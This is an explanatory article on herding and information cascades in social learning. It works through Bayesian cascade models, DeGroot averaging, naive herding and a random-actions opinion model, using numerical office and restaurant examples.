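# Herding in networked social learning: how copied actions override private evidence and make the outcome random

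## What does it mean to learn from what others do?

Social learning means changing one's beliefs after watching what other people do, seeing how it works out for them, or talking with them. It can combine evidence scattered across many people, but it can also lead a whole group to make the same mistake by copying one another. Herding, where everyone ends up taking the same action, can happen in either case.

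Suppose ten colleagues in an office must each choose between two software tools, tool 0 and tool 1. One tool is better for the work they all do, but nobody knows which. Each colleague has some private reason to lean one way, such as a short trial, a review, or a friend's complaint. They never discuss these reasons and see only which tool is open on nearby screens. After a month, all ten use tool 1. How much a newcomer should trust their agreement depends on how they reached it.

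A private signal is evidence about the truth that only one agent sees, such as the result of the short trial. A belief is the probability, between 0 and 1, that an agent assigns to action 1 being the right one. An action is the visible choice, 0 or 1. The network records who observes whom, and the weights record how much attention each agent gives to each neighbour; one agent's weights add up to 1. A network is strongly connected when every agent can influence every other, directly or through others. Colleagues may also make the same choice because it makes files easier to share or because they like to fit in. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of three decades of theory, set those motives aside to focus on people who copy others because those others may know something.

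### What an action hides

An agent who wants to be right as often as possible takes action 1 whenever their belief is above one half. *Opinion exchange dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2017) describes this action as the belief rounded to the nearest whole number. A colleague with a belief of 0.55 and a colleague with a belief of 0.95 both open tool 1, so someone who sees only their screens can't tell which of them is more confident.

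Bayes' rule in odds form shows how much has gone missing. The odds of a belief are the chance that action 1 is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so 0.55 corresponds to odds of about 1.2 to 1 and 0.95 to odds of 19 to 1. The rule for taking in new evidence is

odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if action 1 is right ÷ chance of this evidence if action 0 is right).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A signal that is right 70% of the time has a ratio of 7/3 when it favours tool 1 and 3/7 when it favours tool 0. Starting from even odds, one signal favouring tool 1 gives a belief of 0.7, and two give odds of 49 to 9, or a belief of about 0.845. One signal each way cancels out. The likelihood ratios of independent signals multiply, though the theory usually uses their logarithms, which add.

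Suppose that three colleagues each hold a belief of 0.55 in tool 1 and a fourth, who ran a careful trial, holds a belief of 0.05, all based on independent evidence and starting from even odds. Multiplying their four odds gives about 0.1 to 1 for tool 1, a belief of 0.09, so if they shared what they know, they should all choose tool 0. But their screens show three people using tool 1 and one using tool 0. A clever observer can do only a little better than counting users. If a neighbour who uses tool 1 is equally likely to hold a belief of 0.55 or 0.95, the observer's best estimate from the screen is the average, 0.75, which is too high if the belief is 0.55 and too low if it is 0.95.

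More precise actions reveal more about what a person believes. A trader's exact bid shows what the trader thinks an asset is worth, while a decision to buy or sell shows only whether they think the price is too low or too high. Mossel and Tamuz point out that models that differ only in how much actions reveal can lead to very different outcomes.

### What the group could have known

We can call herding a failure only by comparing it with what the group could have achieved. The obvious standard is full sharing, where everyone reveals their private signal and Bayes' rule is used to combine them. If the signals are independent given the truth, a large group becomes almost certain of the right answer.

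The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave the classic version in 1785. If voters choose between two options, each with the same chance above one half of being right, and are right or wrong independently of each other, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (for odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. With voters who are right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Counting votes is as good as multiplying odds when all signals are equally strong, but it loses information when their strengths differ, as with the careful trial above.

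Independence is a strong assumption, and a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it. Voters still share witnesses, concepts, methods, even a hot and noisy room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats these common causes as the main obstacle to Condorcet's result, because they usually push errors in the same direction. Holding all the common causes fixed restores independence, but in some of those fixed cases the evidence misleads most voters, and a larger group does worse. The entry drops the claim that huge groups are infallible but keeps the claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable. Herding theory usually assumes independent signals anyway. People in a real office probably have less independent evidence than this, but the assumption rules out shared bad evidence as the cause if the group still goes wrong.

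The best-known example of pooling is a competition at a livestock show to guess the dressed weight of an ox. The statistician Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, studied 787 of the entries. On the principle of "one vote one value", he took the median guess as the voice of the people and reported it as 1207 lb, against a true weight of 1198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and corrected these figures to 1208 lb and 1197 lb. The mean guess was also 1197 lb, although individual guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb. This is a single case, and the exact match was partly luck, because the mean of 787 guesses would typically miss by a couple of pounds even if the guesses were independent and free of any common bias.

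### Averaging beliefs instead of copying actions

Under a less demanding standard, agents still share their beliefs but don't use Bayes' rule to combine them. In DeGroot averaging, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each agent repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of their neighbours' beliefs, usually including their own. Agents don't have to work out where an opinion came from. Unlike in herding, neighbours see the full belief, such as 0.55 or 0.95, rather than only the action it is rounded to.

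In *The DeGroot Learning Model*, Wolitzky (2022) works through an example with three agents. Agent 1 gives a weight of 1/3 to each agent, including themselves. Agent 2 gives 1/2 to themselves and 1/2 to agent 1. Agent 3 gives 3/4 to themselves and 1/4 to agent 2. At the start, agent 1 is certain of action 1 and the other two are certain of action 0.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
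| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5/18 | 5/12 | 1/8 |
| Limit | 3/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 |

In round 2, for instance, agent 1 averages 1/3, 1/2 and 0 to get 5/18, while agent 3 takes a quarter of agent 2's 1/2 to get 1/8. The agents eventually reach a consensus of 3/11, or about 0.27.

That number can be found without running the rounds. Each agent has a long-run share of influence on the group, written π. It equals the sum of the influence of everyone who listens to them, including themselves, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives them. For agent 1, π₁ = π₁/3 + π₂/2. Solving the three equations, with the shares summing to 1, gives 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11. The consensus is the average of the starting beliefs under these weights, and since only agent 1 started above zero, it is 3/11. Agent 3 has as much influence as agent 2, even though agent 1 is the only other agent who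 listens to agent 3, because agents in this model gain influence by holding on to their own opinions.

The same weighted average is 3/11 in every row of the table because averaging moves opinion around the network without changing it. The beliefs draw together because, in a strongly connected network, someone with the lowest belief always listens to someone with a higher one. Only cycling can stop them from converging. If agent 1 listens only to the other two and they listen only to agent 1, opinions can swap back and forth forever. In a strongly connected network, a single agent who gives some weight to their own belief prevents this.

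Consensus need not be accurate. Suppose each agent starts with an independent, unbiased but noisy estimate of the truth. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved that the opinions of a large society converge to the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member approaches zero as the society grows. If everyone listens to one person, they will quickly agree on that person's estimate, which may be wrong. The agents are also naive because they fail to correct for hearing the same information several times, as Golub and Jackson note, whereas a Bayesian would correct for it.

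Unlike pooling, averaging can also badly understate the strength of the evidence even when it gets the direction right. If ten colleagues each hold a belief of 0.7 based on independent evidence, averaging gives 0.7, whereas multiplying their odds gives more than 4,700 to 1. Averaging is still useful as a standard because the starting beliefs and the weights fully determine the outcome.

### Why beliefs settle, and where

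A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. A Bayesian's belief is a martingale. Suppose someone's belief in tool 1 is 0.7, and they are about to see another signal that is right 70% of the time. The signal favours tool 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 and raises the belief to about 0.845; otherwise the belief falls to 0.5. The probability-weighted average is still 0.7, because a person who expected new evidence to raise their belief should already have raised it.

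A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. Suppose a trader can buy and sell at a price equal to the belief, and buys when it drops to 0.4 or below and sells when it next reaches 0.6. Each completed round trip earns at least 0.2, and a final unfinished one loses at most 0.4. Because the game is fair, the expected profit is zero, so the expected number of completed round trips is at most two. The same reasoning works for any pair of levels, so the belief can't swing between them forever.

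The public belief is what an observer who saw all past actions but no private signals would believe. It converges, but not necessarily to the truth. If it settles at 0.8 in favour of one action because later actions reveal nothing new, there is a one-in-five chance that this action is wrong, and watching for longer won't change that.

### Herds, cascades and being right

Suppose the public belief in the office that tool 1 is better is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and the next colleague's private signal, also 70% accurate, favours tool 0. Their odds fall to 4 × 3/7, about 1.7 to 1, so they still open tool 1. They would also have opened it if the signal had favoured tool 1. In an information cascade like this, agents act the same way regardless of their private signals, so their actions reveal nothing new. A herd is an endless run of identical actions by all agents.

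Herds and cascades often occur together, and people often confuse them, but neither requires the other. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that in some settings herds must form and cascades never do. Each colleague in such a herd would still choose differently if they received a strong enough contrary signal, but from some point on, no one does. Cascades can also occur without a herd. If every extra user slows down tool 1, a colleague may ignore their own signal and follow the crowd, while a later one finds the tool too crowded and picks the other. A herd may also be entirely healthy, since agents who could see every private signal would also end up all choosing the right action.

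A long row of identical choices doesn't show that anyone ignored what they knew, so it can't by itself distinguish an informational cascade from herd behavior. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, therefore elicited their subjects' beliefs as well as observing their actions.

Agreement on actions is also much weaker than agreement on beliefs. Mossel and Tamuz give a theorem that if Bayesian agents with independent signals come to share the same belief, it is the belief they would have held after pooling every signal. They also give a counterexample for actions. A "Senate" of one hundred agents pools its signals and announces the better-supported action, and everyone else, knowing only that and their own signal, follows. The chance that they are all wrong stays the same however many followers there are. If signals are right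 two times in three, a Senate of one hundred is very rarely wrong, but the same argument holds for a Senate of three. Its majority is wrong 7 times in 27, about 26%, and an outsider with a contrary signal should still follow it. This happens because the signals are bounded, meaning their strength has a ceiling, so no outsider has evidence good enough to overrule the three.

### Two models of the office

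There are two main ways to model herding in the office. In the sequential model, each colleague chooses once, in turn, by applying Bayes' rule to the earlier choices and their own signal. In the random-actions model, they all choose repeatedly. In Leshem and Scaglione's (2017) *The impact of random actions on opinion dynamics*, each agent takes action 1 with probability equal to their belief, then shifts that belief toward their neighbours' actions, so that on average the beliefs follow DeGroot's rule.

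Bayesian agents are a natural model of how people should learn, and they leave the theorist less freedom to pick a rule that gives the desired result. But on a realistic network, the calculations soon become too hard for anyone to do. Simple rules are more plausible for real people and easier to analyse, but the answer may depend on which rule the theorist picks.

In the sequential model, chance determines which signals people receive and in what order, so an office rerun with the same signals in the same order would end up with the same tool, barring ties. In the random-actions model, each action is a new random draw, so two offices that start from identical beliefs can end up with different tools.

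## Why can it be rational to ignore your own evidence?

Two papers set out the sequential model independently in 1992. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) begins with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and 100 diners who arrive one at a time and see where the earlier ones went. Each diner starts with a belief of 0.51 that A is better and has one private signal, and all the signals are of the same quality. Suppose that 99 signals favour B, but the one diner whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner infers that signal from the choice. The two diners' signals cancel out, so the second diner follows the slight initial lean towards A. The third diner knows that the second would have gone to A with either signal, so learns nothing from that choice and faces the same problem as the second. The same reasoning applies to every later diner, so all 100 eat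 at A, although their pooled signals make it practically certain that B is better.

Every diner in this story reasons sensibly. The second diner does as well as possible by going to A, but that choice hides a signal that everyone further back could have used. If the second diner had gone to B, the third and everyone after would have gone there too. Banerjee calls this harm to later people the "herd externality". In a large enough group, people who don't yet know their place in the queue may all agree that the first few should choose without seeing one another's choices.

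Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) starts from even odds instead, which fits the office with two software tools. Each tool is equally likely to be the better one. Colleagues choose one after another, and each has an independent private signal that is right 70% of the time. Everyone knows the order, the odds and how the signals work.

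### One colleague at a time

The first colleague has only a private signal to rely on, and opens the tool that signal supports. Anyone who sees which tool they opened can therefore infer their signal.

Suppose the first colleague opened tool 1. If the second colleague's signal also favours tool 1, their belief rises to about 0.845 and they open it too. If it favours tool 0, the two signals cancel and the second colleague has no reason to prefer either tool. If we assume for now that they then follow their own signal, their choice reveals that signal as clearly as the first colleague's choice did.

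If the first two colleagues chose differently, the third is in the same position as the first, with even odds. If both opened tool 1, the public odds are 49 to 9 in its favour. A signal for tool 0 would cut them to 49/9 × 3/7, or 7 to 3, which is still a belief of 0.7 in tool 1, so the third colleague opens tool 1 whatever their signal. This begins an information cascade. The fourth colleague learns nothing from the third's choice, so they face the same odds of 49 to 9 and also open tool 1 whatever their signal, as does everyone after them.

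Only one tool's lead over the other matters. Until a cascade starts, each choice reveals one signal, so the lead in choices equals the lead in signals. After the choices 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, tool 1 leads by two for the first time, and the seventh colleague is in a cascade.

The order of the signals can decide the outcome. If the first four signals favour tools 1, 1, 0 and 0, the office ends up with tool 1. If the same four arrive as 0, 0, 1 and 1, it ends up with tool 0.

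### The odds of a wrong cascade

Write p for the accuracy of a signal and take the colleagues in pairs, starting from a level score. Both members of a pair are right with probability p², and a correct cascade starts. Both are wrong with probability (1−p)², and a wrong one starts. Otherwise they split, the score is level again, and the next pair begins afresh. The chance that the cascade, when it comes, is wrong is therefore

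(1−p)² ÷ (p² + (1−p)²).

With p = 0.7, this is 0.09 ÷ 0.58, or about 15.5%. Each pair starts a cascade with probability 0.58, so a cascade takes 1/0.58 pairs to start on average, or about 3.4 colleagues. The chance that ten colleagues choose without starting one is 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%.

These figures depend on what people do when their evidence is evenly balanced. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assumed that they toss a fair coin. A second colleague whose signal disagrees with the first choice then joins it half the time, so both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. The chance of a wrong cascade is then 0.195 ÷ 0.79, or 24.7%. The third colleague knows that the second may have tossed a coin, so seeing two choices of tool 1 raises their belief in it to only 0.753. A contrary signal lowers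 that belief to 0.567, which is still enough for them to follow. If people with evenly balanced evidence always copy the person before them instead, the whole office repeats the first choice.

| Rule when torn | Chance that the group is wrong | Average number of choices before a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 15.5% | 3.4 |
| Toss a coin | 24.7% | 2.5 |
| Copy the previous colleague | 30% | 1 |
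| No copying: majority vote of 101 independent signals | 0.0013% | no cascade |

The majority vote fails about once in 77,000 tries. Cascades fail much more often because they depend on only a few signals, however many people join.

Copying still benefits the person who does it, at least under the first two rules. Someone who relied on their own signal would be right 70% of the time. Someone who arrives once a cascade is under way is right 84.5% of the time if people follow their own signal when torn, or 75.3% if they toss a coin. But the group misses most of the accuracy it could have gained. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues takes the gap between one signal's accuracy and certainty, and measures the share of it that people close by watching others. With coin tossing, the share is below one half at every level of signal accuracy, and about 18% when accuracy is 70%. Following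 one's own signal when torn raises that 18% to 48%. A colleague who slightly overrates their own signal will break ties this way, so a little overconfidence early in the queue helps those who come later.

A slightly better-informed leader can make the whole office less accurate. Suppose the first colleague's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone knows it. The first colleague's choice then always outweighs the second colleague's 70% signal, so the second copies it and a cascade starts at once. The whole office is now right 71% of the time, less often than when the first colleague knew no more than anyone else.

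### What a long herd proves

Once the cascade on tool 1 has begun, the public belief stays at 49/58, or about 84.5%, whether five people follow or five thousand. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, point out that a rational diner who sees 98 of 100 people choose a restaurant is no more convinced than one who sees 4 out of 6, because both can infer a lead of only two signals. Two independent signals for tool 0 would bring a newcomer back to even odds, which is why cascades are fragile.

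When a Bayesian group has a belief of 84.5% in an answer, it is right 84.5% of the time. Eyster and Rabin use this property to derive a general limit. A Bayesian who starts from even odds has at most a (1−q)/q chance of ending up with a belief of q or more in the wrong answer. For a belief of 99%, this limit is about 1%.

Suppose tool 0 is better. The public odds on tool 1 start at 1, and their expected value stays at 1 however much evidence arrives. Because odds are never negative, the chance that they reach 99 is at most 1 in 99. Rational herds can therefore be wrong often or be very confident, but not both, so they can't explain a society that is regularly certain of falsehoods.

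### Where the public belief can settle

The public belief is a martingale between 0 and 1, so it must converge. It can't settle at a value where the next action would still have a fair chance of moving it noticeably, so it must settle either at certainty or at a point where actions no longer carry information. In the office example, it can settle only at 0.845 or 0.155, because no colleague ever has a signal strong enough to break the cascade.

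Smith and Sørensen showed that wrong herds are always possible when signals are bounded in this way. If signals are unbounded, so that a colleague may occasionally receive evidence of any strength for either tool, the public belief converges to the truth and everyone eventually chooses correctly.

An example from the survey shows why. Let each private signal be a number s between 0 and 1, with density 2s if tool 1 is better and 2(1−s) if tool 0 is. Someone who had seen only this signal would believe that tool 1 is better with probability s. Suppose tool 1 has attracted a herd and the public odds on it are 99 to 1. A colleague will now open tool 0 only if s is below 0.01, which happens with probability 0.0199 if tool 0 is better and 0.0001 if tool 1 is. Everyone who sees a colleague open tool 0 can therefore infer that this person had strong evidence for it. Because that choice is 199 times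 as likely if tool 0 is better, it cuts the public belief in tool 1 from 0.99 to 0.33, which is enough for one person to overturn the herd.

Conformity, by contrast, is weak evidence. Each colleague who opens tool 1 raises the odds in its favor from r:1 to only (r + 2):1. If the herd is wrong, the chance that the next person defects shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of followers so far. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so someone is certain to defect eventually. If the herd is right, the chance shrinks roughly as 1/n², and the sum stays small. Once the odds reach 99:1, a correct herd has about a 99.5% chance of never breaking.

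Learning can still be slow. A wrong herd at 99 to 1 has a 50% chance of lasting through the next 50 colleagues and about a 10% chance of lasting through the next 450. Every wrong herd eventually ends, but the average wait in this example is infinite. It would be finite if very strong signals were common enough.

The line between bounded and unbounded signals probably matters less in practice than in the theorem. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in the survey that no data could distinguish extremely strong but extremely rare signals from signals that don't exist. Even when signals are bounded, wrong herds are rare if the strongest signals are strong enough. Eyster and Rabin calculate that if the strongest signal for tool 0 would make a colleague 95% sure of it, the group can herd wrongly on tool 1 at most about 5% of the time.

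People may also want different things. Smith and Sørensen (2000) found that beliefs can then settle at a point where past actions don't decisively show anyone which action to choose. People of each type keep splitting between the two actions forever, an outcome known as confounded learning.

Wrong herds also depend on people having only a few options. If each colleague could post an exact belief, the posts would reveal every signal, and the office would learn the truth even from 70% signals. But adding one option can make things worse. In an example from the survey, people choose 0, 1/2 or 1 and lose the square of their distance from the right answer, which is 0 or 1. The first person is 70% sure of the answer their signal favours, so they expect to lose 0.3 by choosing it and 0.25 by choosing 1/2. They choose 1/2 whatever their signal, which reveals nothing, so everyone after them does the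 same. With five evenly spaced options instead of three, the typical size of the group's final error falls from 0.5 to below 0.2.

Banerjee's full model can produce a herd on the wrong option even though people choose from a continuous line of options. One point on the line is right, and a near miss earns nothing. Each person receives a signal with probability a, and the signal points to the right option with probability b; otherwise it points to a random spot. Suppose the first two people have picked the same option and the third has a signal for a different one. The first person's signal is as good as the third's, and the second person's agreement adds some support. The odds that the pair's option is right, rather than the third person's, are 1 + ab/(1−a) to 1. With both probabilities at one half, that is 1.5 to 1, so the third person picks the pair's option. However large the population,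 there is some chance that nobody picks the right option, whereas a large population of independent choosers would almost surely include someone who did.

### When the starting belief matters

With two possible truths, a starting lean towards tool 1 changes how likely each outcome is but not whether the group can herd wrongly, as long as the starting belief rules out neither truth. Economists had expected something similar to hold more widely, but Chen (2026) proved in *Herding with Multiple States* that it can fail with three possible truths.

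Chen's counterexample has two actions and three states of the world. In the office, suppose tool 1 is better if the files are small or large, and tool 0 is better if they are medium-sized. A private signal can nearly rule out small files or nearly rule out large ones, but no signal does both. If small and large files are each at least as likely as medium ones, then tool 1 is the best bet after any signal, so the office is in a cascade.

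If beliefs instead start outside that region, with small, medium and large files in the ratio 3 : 8 : 3, there is a positive chance that every colleague opens tool 1. As they do, the probabilities of small and large files rise equally relative to that of medium files. The public belief gradually approaches one third for each size and goes no further, which leaves a one-in-three chance that tool 1 is wrong.

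If the public belief instead starts at 4 : 7 : 3, the same run of choices leads to a different result. Small files soon become likelier than medium ones. From then on, a colleague would open tool 0 only after a signal that nearly rules out small files, and such a signal doesn't distinguish medium files from large ones. Each further choice of tool 1 therefore makes small files likelier relative to medium ones but leaves the odds between medium and large unchanged. The public belief approaches certainty that the files are small and never enters the cascade region.

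The balanced starting beliefs that allow wrong herds from outside the region are rare. Even together with the few others that can lead to them, they have zero area among all possible starting beliefs. It matters more whether the group starts inside the region, where it herds immediately, or outside it, where it almost always learns. But in the two-state office, a group that starts outside a cascade soon falls into one.

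This result is delicate, because Chen also shows that a slight change to the signals, in one direction, makes wrong herds possible again from every starting belief that rules nothing out. The starting belief also stops mattering in a natural class of problems where the states have an order, each state has a single best action, each action is best over one unbroken range of states, and higher signals point to higher states. The file example breaks the third condition because tool 1 is best at both ends. It helps to check for this structure before assuming that the starting belief won't matter.

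### Followers who treat copies as evidence

Rational colleagues know that the fifth person's choice in a cascade adds no information. If people instead treat each choice as if it reflected only that person's private signal, they show what Eyster and Rabin call "inferential naïvety". They may do this without consciously believing that others ignore the crowd, just because they haven't thought the matter through.

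In the simplest version of the office, naive colleagues act the same way as rational ones. Both follow their own signal when it opposes a lead of one, and both join the crowd when the lead is two. Wrong herds are therefore equally common, at 15.5%, but naive colleagues become more confident. After five choices of tool 1 in a row, a naive colleague multiplies five likelihood ratios of 7/3 and becomes 98.6% confident. After ten, the figure is 99.98%, although the evidence still supports only 84.5%. The naive colleague would then need ten contrary signals to return to even odds, while the rational one would need only two.

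When information is richer, naivety changes the outcome as well as people's confidence. In Eyster and Rabin's model, people receive signals of any strength and choose actions that reveal their exact beliefs. Rational people always learn the truth in this setting. A naive third person counts the first person's signal twice, once directly and once through the second person's belief. The fourth counts it four times and the tenth 256 times. In a simulation with the same signal densities as the example above, about 11% of naive groups converged on complete certainty in the wrong answer.

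This much overcounting can leave people worse off than if they had never looked. If the penalty for an error grows with its fourth power, a group that is certain and wrong 11% of the time loses about 0.11 per person on average. Someone who knew nothing and always chose the midpoint would lose only one sixteenth, or 0.0625. With a squared penalty, the group does better than that person. When naive people's beliefs hover around 90% to 99% for a long time without going any higher, those beliefs are probably wrong. Early evidence has pushed the group one way, and only a steady stream of contrary signals can have kept it from becoming certain.

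*Informational herding with model misspecification* (Bohren, 2016) replaces the extreme assumption of complete naivety with varying degrees of naivety. In its model, some people see all the earlier choices, and the rest act on their private signals alone. Those who see the earlier choices know that the group is mixed but may misjudge the proportions. Because some people always act independently, new evidence keeps arriving, and those who judge the proportions correctly eventually choose correctly.

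Two thresholds, one on each side of the true share of copiers, separate three outcomes:

- If people think copying is much rarer than it is, they overcount agreement, and the group may become permanently certain of the wrong answer.
- If they are roughly right, they learn the truth.
- If they think copying is much more common than it is, they dismiss agreement as empty and treat each dissenting choice as strong news. Their beliefs never settle.

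Errors also become entrenched only if enough people actually copy. For one distribution of bounded signals in Bohren's model, more than 10% of people must be copiers, even if everyone treats all choices as independent. Eyster and Rabin's model is the extreme case, in which everyone copies and nobody realises it. In Bohren's model, small errors in estimating the amount of copying do no lasting harm, so the theory doesn't have to assume that people estimate it exactly.

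### Does the model ask too much of its agents?

Herding theory assumes that people work out what others knew, what those others had inferred from the people before them, and so on back to the start of the queue. Eyster and Rabin think people are unlikely to reason in such a sophisticated way in many settings.

The objection has less force against the basic cascade than it may seem. In the office, anyone could follow the rule of going with the crowd if it leads by two and otherwise trusting their own signal. The rule gives the right action even if the person using it doesn't understand that later choices were copies. We should therefore still expect frequent wrong herds when people skip most of the reasoning. But we should no longer expect people in those herds to be only moderately confident, because that depends entirely on their discounting the copies.

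The rule is simple partly because the set-up is simple. Everyone has to know the order of choices, the accuracy of the signals and what people do when their evidence is evenly balanced. This last point matters because the same two choices justify a belief of 0.845 under one tie-breaking rule and 0.753 under another. In other settings, fully rational behaviour can look odd. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) cite a result that in virtually all settings, fully rational people imitate only to a limited extent and often move away from what some earlier people did.

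A small change to the office example can produce this. Suppose colleagues state their beliefs openly. The first states a belief of 0.7 in tool 1. The second and third both hear the first but not each other, and each adds a favourable signal of their own and states 0.845. The fourth hears all three. Multiplying the second and third colleagues' odds counts the first colleague's signal twice, so the fourth must divide by the first colleague's odds. This gives 49/9 × 49/9 ÷ (7/3), or about 12.7 to 1, a belief of 0.927. Multiplying all three odds instead gives 69 to 1, or 0.986. If the first colleague had been more confident in tool 1 and the second and third had stated the same beliefs, the fourth should be less confident in it.

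Few people would think to subtract an opinion they had just heard. The fourth colleague also needs to know that the second and third heard the first but not each other, and in a real office people often don't know who heard whom.

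## Why do networked agents who copy actions end up all acting alike?

Agents in the random-actions model see what their neighbours do and shift their own beliefs part of the way towards it, without trying to work out who heard whom or what evidence lies behind a choice. Leshem and Scaglione released the model as a preprint in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2018. They present it as a model of social pressure, so agents drift towards what their neighbours do whether or not those neighbours know anything. Any evidence the agents have goes into their starting beliefs and no more arrives later, so all subsequent changes come from copying and chance.

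### The updating rule

In each round t, agent n has a belief xₙ(t) and takes action 1 with probability xₙ(t), and otherwise takes action 0. The agents make these random choices independently of one another. Then they all look at the actions and update at the same time:

xₙ(t+1) = (1 − α) xₙ(t) + α Σₖ wₙₖ aₖ(t).

Here aₖ(t) is agent k's action, either 0 or 1, and wₙₖ is the weight that agent n gives to agent k. The sum is the weighted share of agent n's neighbours who took action 1. The weight on new actions, α, sets how far the belief moves towards that share. For example, a colleague has a belief of 0.6 in tool 1 and sees three of four equally trusted neighbours using it. With α = 0.1, the colleague's belief rises to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.615. Agents may also give weight to their own actions, so someone who happens to open tool 1 in the morning likes it slightly more by the evening.

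The random choice is the least natural part of the model. Someone with a belief of 0.7 who wants to be right as often as possible should take action 1 every time, but an agent in this model takes it only 70% of the time. People who haven't made up their minds may well behave like this with software or restaurants, where they can easily switch back and forth, but the model describes buying a house less well.

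### Two rounds by hand

We can reuse the three agents from the DeGroot example. Agent 1 gives a weight of 1/3 to each agent, including itself. Agent 2 gives 1/2 to itself and 1/2 to agent 1, and agent 3 gives 3/4 to itself and 1/4 to agent 2. Their influence weights are 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11. Here α is 1/2, and the starting beliefs are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2.

Suppose that in round 1 agent 1 takes action 1 and the other two take action 0, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Agent 1 sees a weighted share of 1/3 for action 1, so its probability of taking action 1 moves halfway there, from 0.9 to 0.617. Agent 2 sees a share of 1/2 and stays at 0.5. Agent 3 sees only action 0 and falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

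If agents 1 and 2 take action 1 in round 2 and agent 3 takes action 0, the shares become 2/3, 1 and 1/4, which moves the beliefs to 0.642, 0.75 and 0.175. Replacing each action in the rule with the belief behind it allows a comparison with DeGroot averaging.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Influence-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| After round 1 (actions 1, 0, 0) | 0.617 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.386 |
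| After round 2 (actions 1, 1, 0) | 0.642 | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.511 |
| DeGroot averaging, round 1 | 0.717 | 0.6 | 0.238 | 0.5 |
| DeGroot averaging, round 2 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.283 | 0.5 |

With different draws, all three agents could have taken action 0 in round 2, which had a 17% chance. Their beliefs would then have fallen to 0.308, 0.25 and 0.05.

The DeGroot rows still describe something real. An action is 1 with probability equal to the belief behind it, so its average value is that belief, and agent n's expected next belief is

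(1 − α) xₙ(t) + α Σₖ wₙₖ xₖ(t).

This is DeGroot averaging in which each agent puts an extra weight of 1 − α on their own belief. The rule never multiplies one belief by another, so the match stays exact in every later round. The beliefs after round 2, averaged over all possible draws, are 0.617, 0.629 and 0.283, and these averages all converge to 0.5 in later rounds.

But no single group follows that path. If a thousand offices started with these beliefs, about half would end up with all three agents near 1 and the rest with all three near 0. The average belief across the offices would be 0.5, but no office would end up near it. Leshem and Scaglione write in the journal article that their modified models match the classical ones in expectation, but that actual societies don't follow the classical average.

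### Why the beliefs can't settle in between

An agent's change of belief in one round has two parts:

- a pull, equal to α times the gap between the neighbours' average belief and the agent's own
- noise, equal to α times the gap between the share of neighbours who took action 1 and the neighbours' average belief.

Sarwate and Javidi (2013), in *Distributed Learning of Distributions via Social Sampling*, used this split to explain the outcome of a closely related rule, meant to let the members of a network learn how common each opinion was by passing on one randomly chosen opinion at a time. The pull draws everyone together, but a consensus can last only if it has no noise, which happens only if every agent is certain to take the same action.

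Suppose all three agents reach a belief of 0.6, so the pull is zero. Agent 2's belief must still change in the next round, because the share they see is always 0, 1/2 or 1. At a shared belief of 0 or 1, everyone takes the same action with certainty, so beliefs stop changing.

The fact that actions hide the strength of beliefs can't fully explain why the agents herd, though Leshem and Scaglione blame this loss of nuance. Suppose the same three agents start with beliefs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and always take the action they think more likely to be right. Agents 1 and 2 take action 1, and agent 3 takes action 0. The shares of action 1 they see are 2/3, 1 and 1/4, so their beliefs move towards those values and never cross one half. The group stays split forever, even though its actions hide more about its beliefs than random ones would. If the agents chose at random, agent 3 would still take action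 1 about a quarter of the time and agent 1 would take action 0 about a third of the time, so the split couldn't last.

Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2024), in *Strong Convergence of a Random Actions Model in Opinion Dynamics*, attribute the herding to the randomness of the observed actions. Their model belongs to the CODA family ("continuous opinions and discrete actions"), which researchers developed partly to explain why real groups stay divided when so many models predict agreement. With random actions, the model predicts agreement again. They consider this unrealistic, because people rarely observe full consensus in real groups. But the theorem assumes unlimited time and no new evidence, so a divided group might also be one that hasn't converged yet.

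### What the theorem requires

The theorem is that in a strongly connected network with α strictly between 0 and 1, beliefs converge with probability 1, either all to 0 or all to 1. This holds for any starting beliefs and any network size. The group may end at 0 even if every agent starts at 0.99.

α must be above 0 and below 1 to guarantee that agents end up acting alike. At α = 0, agents never update their beliefs. At α = 1, they discard their old beliefs each round, which can trap them in a cycle. Suppose two agents each give all their weight to the other. If agent 1 takes action 1 and agent 2 takes action 0, agent 1's belief becomes 0 and agent 2's becomes 1, so they are certain to swap actions in the next round and every round after that. If both beliefs start at 0.5, their first actions differ half the time, so half of all runs end in this cycle.

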